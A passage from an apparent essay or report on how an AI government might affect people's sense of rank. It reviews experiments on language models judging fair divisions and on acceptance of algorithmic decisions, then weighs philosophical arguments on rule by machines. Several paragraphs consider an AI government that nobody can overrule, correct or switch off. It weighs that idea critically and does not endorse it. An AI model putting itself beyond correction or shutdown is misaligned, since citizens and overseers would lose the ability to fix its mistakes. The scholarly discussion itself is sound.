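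An AI that spoke for citizens could therefore object to inequalities they would have accepted. Han and colleagues warn that this strictness could block agreements that benefit everyone. The models also almost never gave up a better share so that another pirate could have it, which many people sometimes did.

People's answers depended heavily on the question. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, people said yes 73 per cent of the time. When asked whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate, they chose to keep it only 31 per cent of the time. A government could report either figure as the share of satisfied citizens. The higher figure fits the idea that people are satisfied when they have enough, and the lower one fits the idea that they are satisfied when they wouldn't prefer anyone else's share.

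Han and colleagues also trained two small models on the human answers. One improved mainly by giving the most common answer, and the other became much worse at some of the questions. The data came from only 150 people, so more data might help. But a machine that has only learned what most people say can't help a government find the few people who suffer badly from a low rank.

Neither study tested what happens when people lie. Both gave the models the values as facts, but a real government would have to get them from people who want a larger share.

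### Taking a low place from a machine

Losing may bother a person less when no human chose the winner. If a machine gives Anna the larger house, Bram can't suspect that she got it because the planning officer is her cousin. The Dutch lottery winners mentioned earlier did not make their neighbours less happy, perhaps because nobody thinks a lottery prize is a judgment on those who didn't win.

An accurate, impartial ranking by a machine could hurt more than a biased one, because it is harder to dismiss. A teacher who ranks low in her school can tell herself that the headmaster is a fool. She has fewer excuses if a machine has assessed her work for ten years without prejudice and still ranks her 90th out of 100.

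*Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested part of this in an online experiment on redistributing money. More than 60 per cent of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a human to decide, according to the working paper, and fear of a biased human did not explain why. Yet participants judged the decisions made by humans more favourably.

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022) reports that participants considered a decision fair if it followed some principle of fairness, even one they didn't share, and reacted very negatively to decisions that followed none. An AI government might do well here, since a machine can apply one rule to millions of cases. If part of the anger over low pay comes from pay differences that nobody can explain, a consistent rule could reduce that anger without changing anyone's rank. But Hosseini and Khanna's models gave different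 answers when the order of the names changed, which is the kind of inconsistency people seem to resent.

Other studies suggest that people have no fixed objection to machines. In the scenarios studied in *Worse Than Human?* (2022), consumers preferred an algorithm to a human, mostly because of cost, speed and accuracy. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen found that acceptance depended on the benefits and on how much control people kept, rather than on whether a human or a machine decided, according to AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023). An AI government that nobody can overrule would leave people with very little control, so they would probably be less willing to accept it.

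People may also expect more generosity from a machine. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes an experiment on sharing £10 with another person, who has no say in the split. About 40 per cent of participants thought an equal split was most appropriate, whether a human or a language model made the decision. But nearly twice as many participants thought it most appropriate to give everything away when the model decided as when a human did.

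All these experiments were about money or services, not rank. A better test would give people the same low place in a ranking they care about, tell half of them that a human assigned it and half that a machine did, and compare how satisfied the two groups are a few months later.

### Being ruled by a machine

Some people may object to having any ruler at all. The philosopher Niko Kolodny calls this the *subordination complaint*. *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule* (Müller, 2023) explains the complaint as an objection to political rule placing people below others who ought to be their equals. It applies even to a wise and generous ruler, just as the tenant farmer could object to standing at the back door of a landlord who charged a fair rent.

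Replacing the ruler with a machine might answer the complaint. Kolodny thinks that laws made by people long dead don't make anyone inferior, because the living have no social relations with the dead. Sparks and Jayaram apply this to machines, which they say can't be our social superiors either. Kolodny also notes that a procedure can treat people equally by giving none of them any influence, as a lottery does. An AI government that ignored everyone's vote would treat people equally in this sense, though many would surely prefer an equal vote to none.

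Suppose 1,000 citizens are equal to one another but have a human ruler above them. Under the score used earlier (people below minus people above), the ruler scores +1,000 and each citizen scores −1. If a machine replaces the ruler and nobody compares themselves with it, every citizen scores 0. If citizens see the machine as standing above them, each still scores −1. Chess players seem not to mind that a computer plays better than they do, but citizens might mind a machine that decides what they may build.

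Müller thinks replacing the ruler with a machine doesn't remove the inequality. Algorithms can make power more predictable and less discriminatory, but the people who deploy them still have power over everyone else. This reply is strong as long as somebody can change or switch off the machine, because that person then stands above the other citizens. If nobody can, the reply is much weaker, but the citizens can no longer correct the machine's mistakes.

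Sparks and Jayaram worry that rule by a machine could feel like rule by an upper caste, even though no human belongs to it. In a caste system, the upper castes judge the lower ones but are beyond reproach. A prisoner can at least blame the judge who sentenced him, and she may feel it. People can criticise a machine's decision, but it makes little sense to resent the machine, and its designers can say that they didn't foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure whether equality requires someone to blame or only the ability to complain. The more pessimistic *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that algorithmic government suppresses dispute even more than Leviathan, the all-powerful state that Thomas Hobbes imagined.

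The argument that machines can't be our superiors also assumes that they have no will. Sparks and Jayaram say they are not considering very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. But a machine that could understand why Bram envies Anna, bargain with both of them and plan a country's future might well seem to have one. The abilities that would make an AI government good at dealing with people who care about standing could also make those people feel inferior to it.

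An AI government would also abolish some of the highest positions that people compete for. Someone who only wants not to rank below others might be glad that nobody can be prime minister any more. But someone who has wanted to lead the country since childhood would lose the chance to try, as would her rivals.
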